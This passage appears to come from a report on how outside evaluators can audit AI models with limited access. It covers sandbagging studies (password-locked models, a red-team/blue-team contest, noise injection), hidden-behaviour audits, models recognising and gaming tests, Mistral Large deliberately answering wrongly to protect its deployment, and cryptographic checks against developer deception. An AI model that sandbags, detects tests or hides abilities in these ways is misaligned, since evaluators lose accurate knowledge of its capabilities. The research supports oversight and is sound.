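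A better comparison tests the same model with different names. The researchers gave the fixed techniques all the information about one of the models, then repeated the test with four other politicians in place of the real beneficiary. The detection rate was 18% for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others. In principle, an evaluator could search for an unknown loyalty by testing many combinations of beneficiary and condition this way. With 100 beneficiaries, 20 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a search over even a moderately broad range too expensive. A well-funded evaluator might manage this one, but it could find the loyalty only if its lists included the right name and condition.

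Examining the training data worked better than prompting the model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from the training data for how concerning they were. Even when only about 3% of the data was harmful, one of the three conversations that received the highest rating was harmful, which would have been enough to start an investigation. An evaluator who isn't allowed to read the training data could ask the developer to run this search as an approved computation and release only the number of conversations that received the highest rating.

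## Checking whether the model did its best

When a model does nothing dangerous on any approved prompt, the evaluator still has to explain the low score. The model may lack the ability, but a capable model can also score low because the evaluator's prompts and tools were too weak, because the developer trained it to refuse such tasks, or because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

Evaluators can rarely tell from a transcript which explanation is right. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5, for example, the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and in an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. These may be real limits, or clearer instructions might have fixed them. An evaluator can check for weak elicitation with only ordinary API access.

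Refusals are usually visible, and the developer can remove most of them by supplying a version of the model without refusal training. In one such test, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign. But a model that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily tried. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that training against explicit refusals can produce a model that attempts the task and quietly does badly.

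Sandbagging is harder to identify because the evaluator may see only ordinary wrong answers. Researchers study it by hiding abilities in models and checking whether a method finds them.

### Abilities locked behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The locked abilities included programming, mathematics and answering multiple-choice questions. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking the model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but attaching a French dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

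Prompting alone, with worked examples, simple jailbreaks or guesses at the password, did not raise the scores unless a guess was very close to the real password. Fine-tuning usually worked, and on tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from.

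Fine-tuning had two weaknesses that matter for audits:

- **Poor demonstrations recovered only part of the ability.** After training on answers from a weaker model, the locked models did better than that model but often fell well short of their own best, however many answers they saw. An evaluator may therefore underestimate a model that is better than anyone who could write the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this problem in Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
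- **Reinforcement learning needed some initial success.** This method requires no demonstrations. The model makes many attempts, a grader marks them, and training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. It recovered most of the programming ability when the locked model's visible answers were good enough, but it struggled in mathematics, where they were very poor. If a model never gives a good answer, training has nothing to strengthen.

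These locks were fairly simple. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tested more robust ones, and fine-tuning still recovered hidden abilities, according to *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024). However, the researchers in both studies knew that the models had hidden abilities. A real evaluator doesn't know whether a model has any, and may also accuse an honest model of hiding them.

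### A contest between two teams

The UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested for both kinds of mistake in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. Both were made from a 70-billion-parameter model that the red team had trained to imitate one with 8 billion. Cedar underperformed on almost everything unless the prompt began with a password, a string of meaningless symbols. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was the indentation of the instructions describing its tools, and it did better with two spaces than with the usual four.

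The other three models were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model, padded to look larger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internals, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit to deploy. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where it wasn't (92%), than on the hacking exercises, where it was (75%).

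In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It now recognised Cedar as a sandbagger and dropped its accusation against Maple, but it also cleared Oak. It ended with two correct verdicts out of five. The table includes analysis the researchers did after the contest.

| Method | Access needed | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Prompts only | Nothing suspicious | Suspicious failures with tools | Many false alarms |
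| Varying the prompt | Prompts only | Little gain | Gain of 8 points on hacking | Often similar gains |
| Deception probes | Internals | Clear warning, which the team did not trust | No useful signal | False alarms, for example from double negatives |
| Training on one example of the same task | Fine-tuning | Fully unlocked | Gain of about 35 points on hacking, found only afterwards | Some gains of about 10 points |
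| Training on other tasks | Fine-tuning | Large gains | Almost no gain on hacking | Some gains |
| Training not to refuse | Fine-tuning | No gain | No gain | No gain |

A deception probe is a simple formula that scores how closely a model's activations resemble those recorded when the model was told to be dishonest. The probe gave the best evidence available in the first phase, but the team had no reliable way to separate real warnings from those caused by the double negatives.

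The blue team's failure to catch Oak is the most important result for a restricted-query audit. The team didn't have time to train Oak on a hacking example, so it used reasoning and programming instead. Oak's hacking score didn't improve, and the team took this as evidence that Oak wasn't hiding any hacking ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had found a similar limit. In their experiments, demonstrations in one locked subject also unlocked others, even when each had its own password, but demonstrations in a subject that was never locked helped little. An evaluator who may fine-tune a model only on permitted subjects therefore learns little about whether the model is hiding an ability in a forbidden one.

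Training was better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it had occurred, because honest models also improved with training, sometimes by as much as a sandbagging model might. Most honest models reached nearly 100% on noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the demonstrated moves. Training also raised Oak's hacking score by far more than the 13 points that its password unlocked, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

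The contest is only weak evidence about how often training works. Training unlocked both sandbaggers in the final game, but two successes out of two are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%. The researchers also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags to pursue its own goal. Such a model could perform well in training to avoid being changed, then underperform elsewhere. But it might have to plan its underperformance in its written reasoning, where an evaluator could read the plan. Cedar didn't need to plan, because the red team had trained the behaviour into it directly.

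### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues proposed a method that needs no demonstrations. They add small random numbers to a model's weights and test it again. This noise normally makes a model perform worse. If the model is sandbagging, however, the noise may disrupt its tendency to underperform before damaging its underlying ability, which would raise its score.

For each test, they tried about a hundred strengths of noise with five random patterns, then divided the best score by the score without noise. In all 17 combinations of model and benchmark where they had told the model to do badly, this ratio was significantly higher than when the same model answered honestly. One model's score on grade-school science questions rose tenfold, while the ratios for models answering honestly ranged from 1.00 to 1.14.

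Their most realistic case involved Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. The researchers told it to do its best on 30 mathematics problems but let it read a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of the problems and wrote in its reasoning that it was giving wrong answers to protect its deployment. With two of the noise patterns, it solved all 30 and no longer mentioned the note.

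The method worked less well on the red team's models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that a version tried after the contest gave an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. Noise therefore seems to work better on a model instructed to fail than on one trained to imitate a weaker model. The best of some 500 noisy copies is also likely to owe part of its score to luck, so an evaluator should retest it on new questions.

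Noise injection is still attractive when access is limited, because the evaluator doesn't need to see the weights it changes. The developer could run the procedure as an approved computation and return only the score at each noise level. A large rise in the score would be good evidence of hidden ability, but no rise would be only weak evidence against it.

### Why prompting did better in AuditBench

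In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that prompting worked better than methods that use a model's internals. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any was right.

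With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI model write many text openings, which the tested model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the models' internals did less well overall, and one that pushed the models toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models began reporting faults they didn't have.

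These results don't contradict the sandbagging contest, because Sheshadri and colleagues hid behaviours rather than abilities. A model's habit of flattering everyone shows up in ordinary conversation, but a model can hide an ability just by giving a wrong answer. The comparison of tools also left out fine-tuning, the method that worked best against Cedar.

The study also shows that access doesn't guarantee results. When the investigator had a basic version of the text-continuation tool, it left the tool unused in two-thirds of its runs. On the models that were hardest to audit, nine of the twelve added tools gave worse results than conversation alone, and none improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator who negotiates access to internals should also plan for the time and expertise needed to use it.

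### The Volkswagen comparison

A product can pass a test by behaving differently during it. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory. The software then lowered the engine's emissions, which were substantially higher on the road. Regulators call such a component a defeat device.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the term to AI and defines a defeat device by three parts: something that distinguishes tests from real use, a concealed change of behaviour that depends on it, and a resulting advantage on the test's stated criterion. A sandbagging model qualifies if a low score gets it approved, but a model that openly refuses a dangerous request does not, because it conceals nothing. The definition covers devices that a developer installs and ones that a model learns in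 training.

It also covers substitution, where a developer submits one version of a model for testing and releases another. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking of language models, where it briefly came second. Meta released a different version to the public.

The Volkswagen case began when researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and got results that did not match those from the laboratory. Ferrara proposes a similar procedure for AI models, in which the evaluator keeps the task the same and varies one kind of cue at a time, such as the prompt's format, the user's apparent identity or signs of monitoring. If only one kind of cue changes the model's performance, the model may be using it to detect tests. The procedure needs only prompts, but Ferrara hasn't yet validated it, and it would miss a cue that nobody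 thought to vary. For example, evaluators could easily overlook Oak's password, which is the indentation of the tool instructions.

The comparison with cars is less helpful for dangerous abilities. A car produces exhaust whenever someone drives it, so a road test always has something to measure. But a model may answer millions of ordinary questions without anyone asking it to attack a power station, leaving no real-world result to compare with a low test score on that task. Comparing tests with real use is more promising for everyday behaviour, such as whether an agent respects a warning, if the developer shares records of that use.

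### How well models recognise a test

A model can adjust its behaviour to tests only if it can detect them, and recent models are fairly good at this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best.

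*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe of models' internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found the ability to recognize tests in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

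A model that recognises a test may not underperform on it, and the evidence on how recognition affects behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the rate in opposite directions.

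In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that was easy to cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative and chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

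Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Evaluators therefore have no standard way to correct the score of a model that recognises tests.

Developers don't yet supply a good estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's investigators examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed. The objection is fair, because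 an evaluator needs to know the size of the effect more than its frequency.

There is much less direct evidence of models hiding abilities unprompted. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises a year-old UK AI Security Institute report, which found that models could sandbag when told to but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Researchers gave Mistral Large a motive to underperform but did not instruct it to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that those capabilities, and the models' awareness of evaluations, may be greater than the company believes.

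### What a pass is worth

A good test can be much less useful if the model might be sandbagging. Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and the model passes if the test doesn't find it. Models without the capability pass 95% of the time, and models that have it but don't sandbag pass 5% of the time.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability. Of the 800 that lack it, 760 pass the audit. If the other 200 are all honest, 10 of them also pass. Then 10 of the 770 models that pass have the capability, so a pass lowers the chance that a model has it from 20% to 1.3%.

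Suppose that half of the capable models hide the capability and always pass. All 100 hiders and 5 of the 100 honest ones pass, so 105 of the 865 passing models are dangerous, or 12%. If all 200 hide it, the figure is 200 out of 960, or 21%. That is slightly higher than before the test, because some harmless models fail and no hiders do.

The test is equally accurate on honest models in all three cases. The cases differ in the share of capable models that hide their abilities, which an evaluator can't learn from any number of passes. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous stays below 5% only if no more than about 16% of capable models are hiding.

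An audit regains much of its usefulness if elicitation can get a model to show the capabilities it was hiding. The table assumes that, once this happens, the model does as badly on the safety test as a capable model that hides nothing.

| Share of capable models that hide | Chance of the capability after a pass | If elicitation unlocks half of the hiders | If it unlocks 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
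| 10% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 12.1% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 20.8% | 12.1% | 3.7% |

Training sometimes improves honest models, so it could also cause more harmless ones to fail. If 80% of harmless models passed instead of 95%, the worst figure in the last column would rise only from 3.7% to 4.3%, but a failure would be much weaker evidence of danger. With all capable models hiding and 90% of them unlocked, the chance that a model that failed was dangerous would drop from 81% to 52%. Stronger elicitation therefore mainly disadvantages developers of harmless models, which gives them a legitimate reason to dispute how the evaluator interprets a failure.

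### The least an evaluator should demand

Evaluators of leading models often have to work with less than these experiments call for. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access through a programming interface, with visible reasoning. Visible reasoning could expose a model that plans its underperformance in words, as Mistral Large did. It would probably not expose one like Cedar, whose transcripts gave the blue team nothing to suspect. Before accepting a low score as a sign that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an evaluator should insist on at least the following:

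1. The developer supplies a version without refusal training, and the evaluator counts any remaining refusals separately from failed attempts.

2. The model gets the best tools and prompts the developer knows of, and a computing budget large enough that spending more no longer improves the score.

3. The evaluator repeats some tasks with different formats and different stated purposes. This needs only prompts, and a large change in the score would show that the original result depended on how the test looked.

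4. Somebody fine-tunes the model on good demonstrations of each kind of task that matters and tests it on tasks it hasn't seen. One demonstration may be enough for long tasks, but multiple-choice tests may need hundreds. If good demonstrations don't exist, reinforcement learning is the fallback, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. A developer that won't give the evaluator fine-tuning access can run the training itself as an approved computation and return the scores.

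5. The same procedure has to work on models that are known to be hiding the ability. The developer could lock several copies of its model with different passwords and mix them with honest copies, without telling the evaluator which are which. Unlocking ten out of ten would show, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 74% on locks of that kind.

6. Both sides agree in advance that the highest score the model reaches on unseen tasks, including after fine-tuning, is the one they will compare with the danger level. The evaluator then doesn't have to prove that the model was sandbagging, which the blue team found much harder than bringing out the ability.

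If the developer refuses the fourth demand, the evaluator can still publish the score, but should describe it as what the model did when prompted. In the worked example, the reader would then have to allow for a remaining risk of 1.3% to 21%, depending on how likely a capable model is to hide its capabilities.

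## Checking that an answer is true and concerns the right model

Even good elicitation is of little use if the auditor is testing the wrong model. A developer could submit one version and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick, or route the evaluator's requests, and no one else's, to a more restrained version. Or it could submit the right model and then change the product a week later, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a 2020 study of political polarization on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

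False answers about the right model do similar damage, and the totals alone can't expose a consistent lie about a task.

### Identifying a model from its answers

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to detect from outside when a company sells access to a well-known model but secretly answers with a cheaper one. The substitute may be a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

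| Method | Result | How a provider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the writing style | 49% to 52% correct on quantized copies, where guessing gets 50% | No effort needed |
| Asking the model what it is | It names its family and maker, but is right about its size or precision less than 5% of the time | Add a hidden instruction to claim another name |
| Comparing benchmark scores | On one test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8% | Recognise benchmark questions and send them to the real model |
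| Comparing many outputs statistically | No better than chance when 20% of the answers come from the copy | Use the substitute for only some requests |
| Comparing word probabilities | A strong signal, if the tester has a reference copy | Stop releasing the probabilities |

Statistical tests have since improved. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs only text and looks for individual responses that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute model, the test raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that used the claimed model.

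Those services ran open models, so the researchers knew what the real model's answers should look like. An evaluator of a closed model has no copy to compare with, but it can save the answers it received during the audit and later send the same prompts from an ordinary customer account the developer won't recognise. A clear difference between the two sets of answers would show something has changed, though the cause might be a new safeguard or hidden instruction rather than new weights.

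Failing to detect a quantized copy matters little in a safety audit, because the copy is about as capable as the original. A version with extra training in one dangerous field is more worrying, and these tests could miss it if its answers to ordinary questions barely changed.

### When the developer can adjust its answers

An online platform can hide the real reason for a decision by inventing a harmless rule that produces the same decision for that customer, then giving that rule as its explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but gives each of them an acceptable reason. A single explanation can never expose the lie, because some harmless rule always fits a single decision.

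Two decisions can expose it if the customers match on everything the company admits to using but get different results. Le Merrer and Trédan looked for such contradictions in 30 small neural networks that judged the credit risk of bank clients. Replacing a client's employment, age, foreigner status, and sex and marital status with another client's changed 4.25% of the decisions. Replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. At those rates, a 99% chance of finding a contradiction takes about 107 and 1,700 pairs, respectively. (The paper's own figures of 160 and 2,555 correspond to 99.9%.)

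An evaluator can look for the same kind of contradiction in a developer's reasons for refusing. If the developer says it withheld one transcript because the text names a supplier, but releases another that names the same supplier, the stated reason is false or incomplete.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a company that answers honestly during the audit and then switches models. The new model has to repeat the recorded answers, in case the evaluator asks again, but may answer every other question differently. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' approval rates, which can be anything from −1 to 1. If the company's models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, the width of the range of possible bias after the switch is

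2 − (share of group 1 tested + share of group 2 tested)

After an evaluator has tested 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8 wide, out of a possible 2. The width depends only on how many people are tested in each group, so no way of choosing them beats picking at random. In experiments with simpler models, the more flexible models also left more room for manipulation.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions and the worst possible switch. It doesn't rule out accurate measurement of the current model. But language models are very flexible, so test answers alone offer little protection against a later switch.

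A company may also give the evaluator different answers from the ones it gives everyone else. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied an evaluator who already knows some of the correct answers and checks whether the company's replies match them. They proved that this check gives no protection if the company knows what the evaluator knows, because the company can then choose replies that look fair and match those answers.

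Suppose outside researchers have recorded a model solving 30 of the 200 security tasks, and the developer doesn't know which 30. If the developer has a 20% chance of reporting each solved task as a failure, the chance that it reports all 30 correctly is 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. If it knew which 30 the researchers had recorded, it could falsify only the others, so evaluators should keep some of their evidence secret until they have all the answers.

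### Committing to the weights

A developer can rule out an undetected switch of models by publishing a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. In practice, nobody can find different weights that give the same code, or recover the weights from a well-designed code.

Tinfoil (2026) describes a tool that makes such a code with a hash tree. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code that changes unpredictably if even one digit of the data changes. The tool hashes the weights in blocks, then hashes the resulting codes together, level by level, until only one remains. The developer publishes this last code, called the root. If each step combines two codes, the developer can show that one block out of a million belongs to the committed model by revealing that block and about 20 codes from the tree.

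The developer should publish the root before it sees the evaluator's questions, so that it can't train the model on them. The commitment should also cover the hidden instructions, safeguards and software settings, because changing any of them can change what the model does. Every update to the weights, however small, produces a new root, so the agreement has to say which updates require new tests.

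A developer can commit to test results in the same way. If it commits to all 200 results before the first question, it can't change the result for task 57 later. But it could have committed to a false result. A commitment to the weights also doesn't show that those weights produced a particular answer, so the evaluator needs evidence about the run itself.

### Running the test in secure hardware

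*Attestation* can supply this evidence. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside secure hardware, like the enclave in the GPT-2 trial. A test of this kind could work as follows:

1. The developer commits to the weights, and both sides approve the test program.
2. A processor loads the program and the weights into a sealed area and calculates their codes.
3. The processor signs the codes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
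4. The evaluator checks the signature, compares the codes with the agreed ones, and sends the questions in encrypted form.
5. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, with a signature.

To show that the test result applies to the product, the developer also has to run its public service in secure hardware. The evaluator can then compare the root that customers see with the root from the test.

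The slowdown is small. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 chip, and secure mode reduced its throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. A leading model runs on many chips at once, which makes the engineering harder.

The evaluator must trust both the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of a machine that the developer probably controls. In the BadRAM attack, published in 2024, researchers used about $10 worth of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size, which let them forge attestations on AMD server processors. AMD issued a fix, but an evaluator should still inspect the machine or have a third party host it.

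### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on trusting the hardware. Checking the proof can be much faster than doing the original computation. A simple test of matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a language model's computation, illustrates why.

Suppose a developer claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives C. The evaluator picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about a trillion multiplications of individual numbers by the ordinary method, while the check takes 300 million. If C is wrong in even one place, the two results will almost certainly differ, as long as the developer didn't know r in advance.

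The evaluator in this example sees the matrices. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to the secret numbers and proves that they satisfy the required equations, without revealing anything else about them.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves in this way that a committed model produced a response. Its developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives FlashProve's speed as 17.4 tokens a second for a single request, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens. Batches of 24 requests raise the speed to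 about 111 tokens a second.

The table compares FlashProve with Sable, which Solberg released the same month (*Sable*, 2026). The FlashProve figures come mainly from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | About 32 billion |
| Computing time compared with an ordinary run | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
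| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

Sable is meant for open models, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve suits closed models better, but by default, according to Solberg, each proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. Neither setting shows that the reply is complete, so a developer could cut off the dangerous end of an answer and still prove the rest.

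Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. In FlashProve, this changes the model's most likely next token at 7% to 9% of positions, so the developer would have to serve the whole-number version for the proofs to apply to its product. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that keeps the usual arithmetic and proves that it stayed within set rounding limits.

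Part of FlashProve's security relies on machine-checked mathematics, but Pogorelec reports that its developers don't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the working code all match. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

Even so, proving responses to short prompts is already practical. Proving 30,000 responses of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 78 hours and produce 563 GB of proofs. If the developer first commits to all the responses, the evaluator can request proofs for only 300 chosen at random, which takes less than an hour. If 1% of the responses are false, the sample will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one is false, the sample will miss it 99% of the time, so the evaluator should always demand proof for the few answers that matter most. Long agent tasks are still impractical to prove because they go far beyond 1,024 tokens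 and depend on tools outside the model.

### The warhead precedent

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They want to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead before a country dismantles it, but they aren't allowed to learn its design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to answer this one yes-or-no question.

The inspectors send neutrons through the object and count how many reach each detector on the far side. Those counts alone would reveal the warhead's design, so the host country secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring a genuine warhead's total to an agreed number. If the agreed total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead lets about 1,800 neutrons through to a certain detector, the host preloads that detector with about 3,200. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 5,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about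 its shape. If a dummy lets 2,500 neutrons through, the detector shows about 5,700. That is about 700 too many, while normal random variation is only about 70.

The host could preload a second set of detectors to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the inspectors test the object alongside a reference warhead and randomly choose which set of detectors to use on each. A host that prepared a special set for the dummy would escape detection half of the time in one round, but only about 3% of the time over five rounds.

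All of this depends on having a genuine reference warhead. The inspectors can take one from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm those with dummies. An evaluator can similarly check a model's identity by comparing the tested model's root with the root that randomly chosen customers receive.

The warhead test shows that two objects are the same, which is all the inspectors need to know. An evaluator wants to know which dangerous capabilities a new model has, and nobody has a reference model that settles this for every new one. A match with a model known to be harmless would be reassuring, but a new model won't match. The mismatch wouldn't show that the new model is dangerous, since two models can have different weights and behave alike.

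### Statements, interviews, records and penalties

Proofs about a developer's computations can't establish some facts, such as whether it has a stronger version it didn't submit. METR's GPT-5 checklist relied on written answers for such facts. A written answer is more useful if a named executive signs it, it identifies the model by its root, and it describes what the company did to find out. For example, "We searched all test results since March and found no higher score" is easier to disprove than "we know of no higher score".

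The evaluator can test the statement by separately interviewing several people who ran the tests, asking which version of the model they used and what the best result was. Their answers may agree because they are true or because the company coached the staff, so the evaluator should also ask about details that appear in the records. Staff need protection from retaliation if they contradict the company.

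The evaluator should choose which records to check. Suppose a developer has 500 test records and has falsified 10. A random sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one false record, and a sample of 130 has about a 95% chance. The evaluator still needs the original logs to recognise a false record. A run that the developer left off the list can't appear in any sample, but it may show up as unexplained computing time in the bills.

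Even complete records may not reveal that a developer trained several similar models and submitted the one that looked best. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) points out that repeating the training with the same code and data would not expose this, because it would reproduce the chosen model. The developer would have to register its selection method in advance, and the evaluator would check the code and data against that method.

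These checks work better if lying carries a large penalty. If a false statement is worth $10 million to a developer and the evaluator has a 5% chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to make lying unprofitable on average. With a 50% chance, the threshold falls to $20 million. Penalties also make technical checks that require less computation more useful. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider commit to the steps of a computation and reveal only a random few. This is weaker than a full proof, but may be enough to deter a company that would face a large penalty if caught.

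### What a valid proof leaves open

A complete proof of a model's response shows that the committed weights, given a particular input and settings, produce a particular output. It doesn't show that the input contained the trigger, that the model performed as well as it could, or that the grader marked the output correctly.

A proof that the model solved 13 of tasks 41 to 61 doesn't show whether it solved task 57. An evaluator with proof of every answer still has to check whether the questions cover the danger and whether true answers could mislead.

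## True answers that hide what matters

An evaluator can be misled even if the developer proves every answer it gives, because the true answer to a question can be the same for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. This truthful masking can be deliberate, or it can happen by accident when the evaluator asks a poor question and the developer answers it. In either case, the evaluator needs a follow-up question whose true answer would be different for the two models.

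### A single threshold

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much AI has sped up a developer's research. The speedup is between 1x (no change) and 3x. The evaluator asks whether it is at least 2x, and the developer truthfully answers no. The answer would be the same if the speedup were 1.05x, which is barely noticeable, or 1.97x, which is almost a doubling.

The evaluator can follow up by asking about the midpoint of the remaining range, and then repeating this. If the multiple is 1.97, the questions go like this:

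| Is it at least... | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 2? | No | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5? | Yes | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1.75? | Yes | 1.75 to 2 |
| 1.875? | Yes | 1.875 to 2 |
| 1.9375? | Yes | 1.9375 to 2 |
| 1.96875? | Yes | 1.96875 to 2 |
| 1.984375? | No | 1.96875 to 1.984375 |

Each answer halves the range, so seven answers narrow it from 2 to 2/2⁷, or about 0.016. If the multiple is 1.05, the evaluator learns that it lies between 1.047 and 1.063. A developer that doesn't want to release the figure has just as much reason to refuse to answer the later threshold questions, so the evaluator should agree on the number of questions in advance.

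This method finds the developer's estimate, which may be uncertain. METR's benchmark analysis put the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9. But Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Narrowing such an estimate to within 0.016 would be pointless. A better follow-up is "What range do you get from all the methods of analysis you consider reasonable?"

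### Averages and rounding

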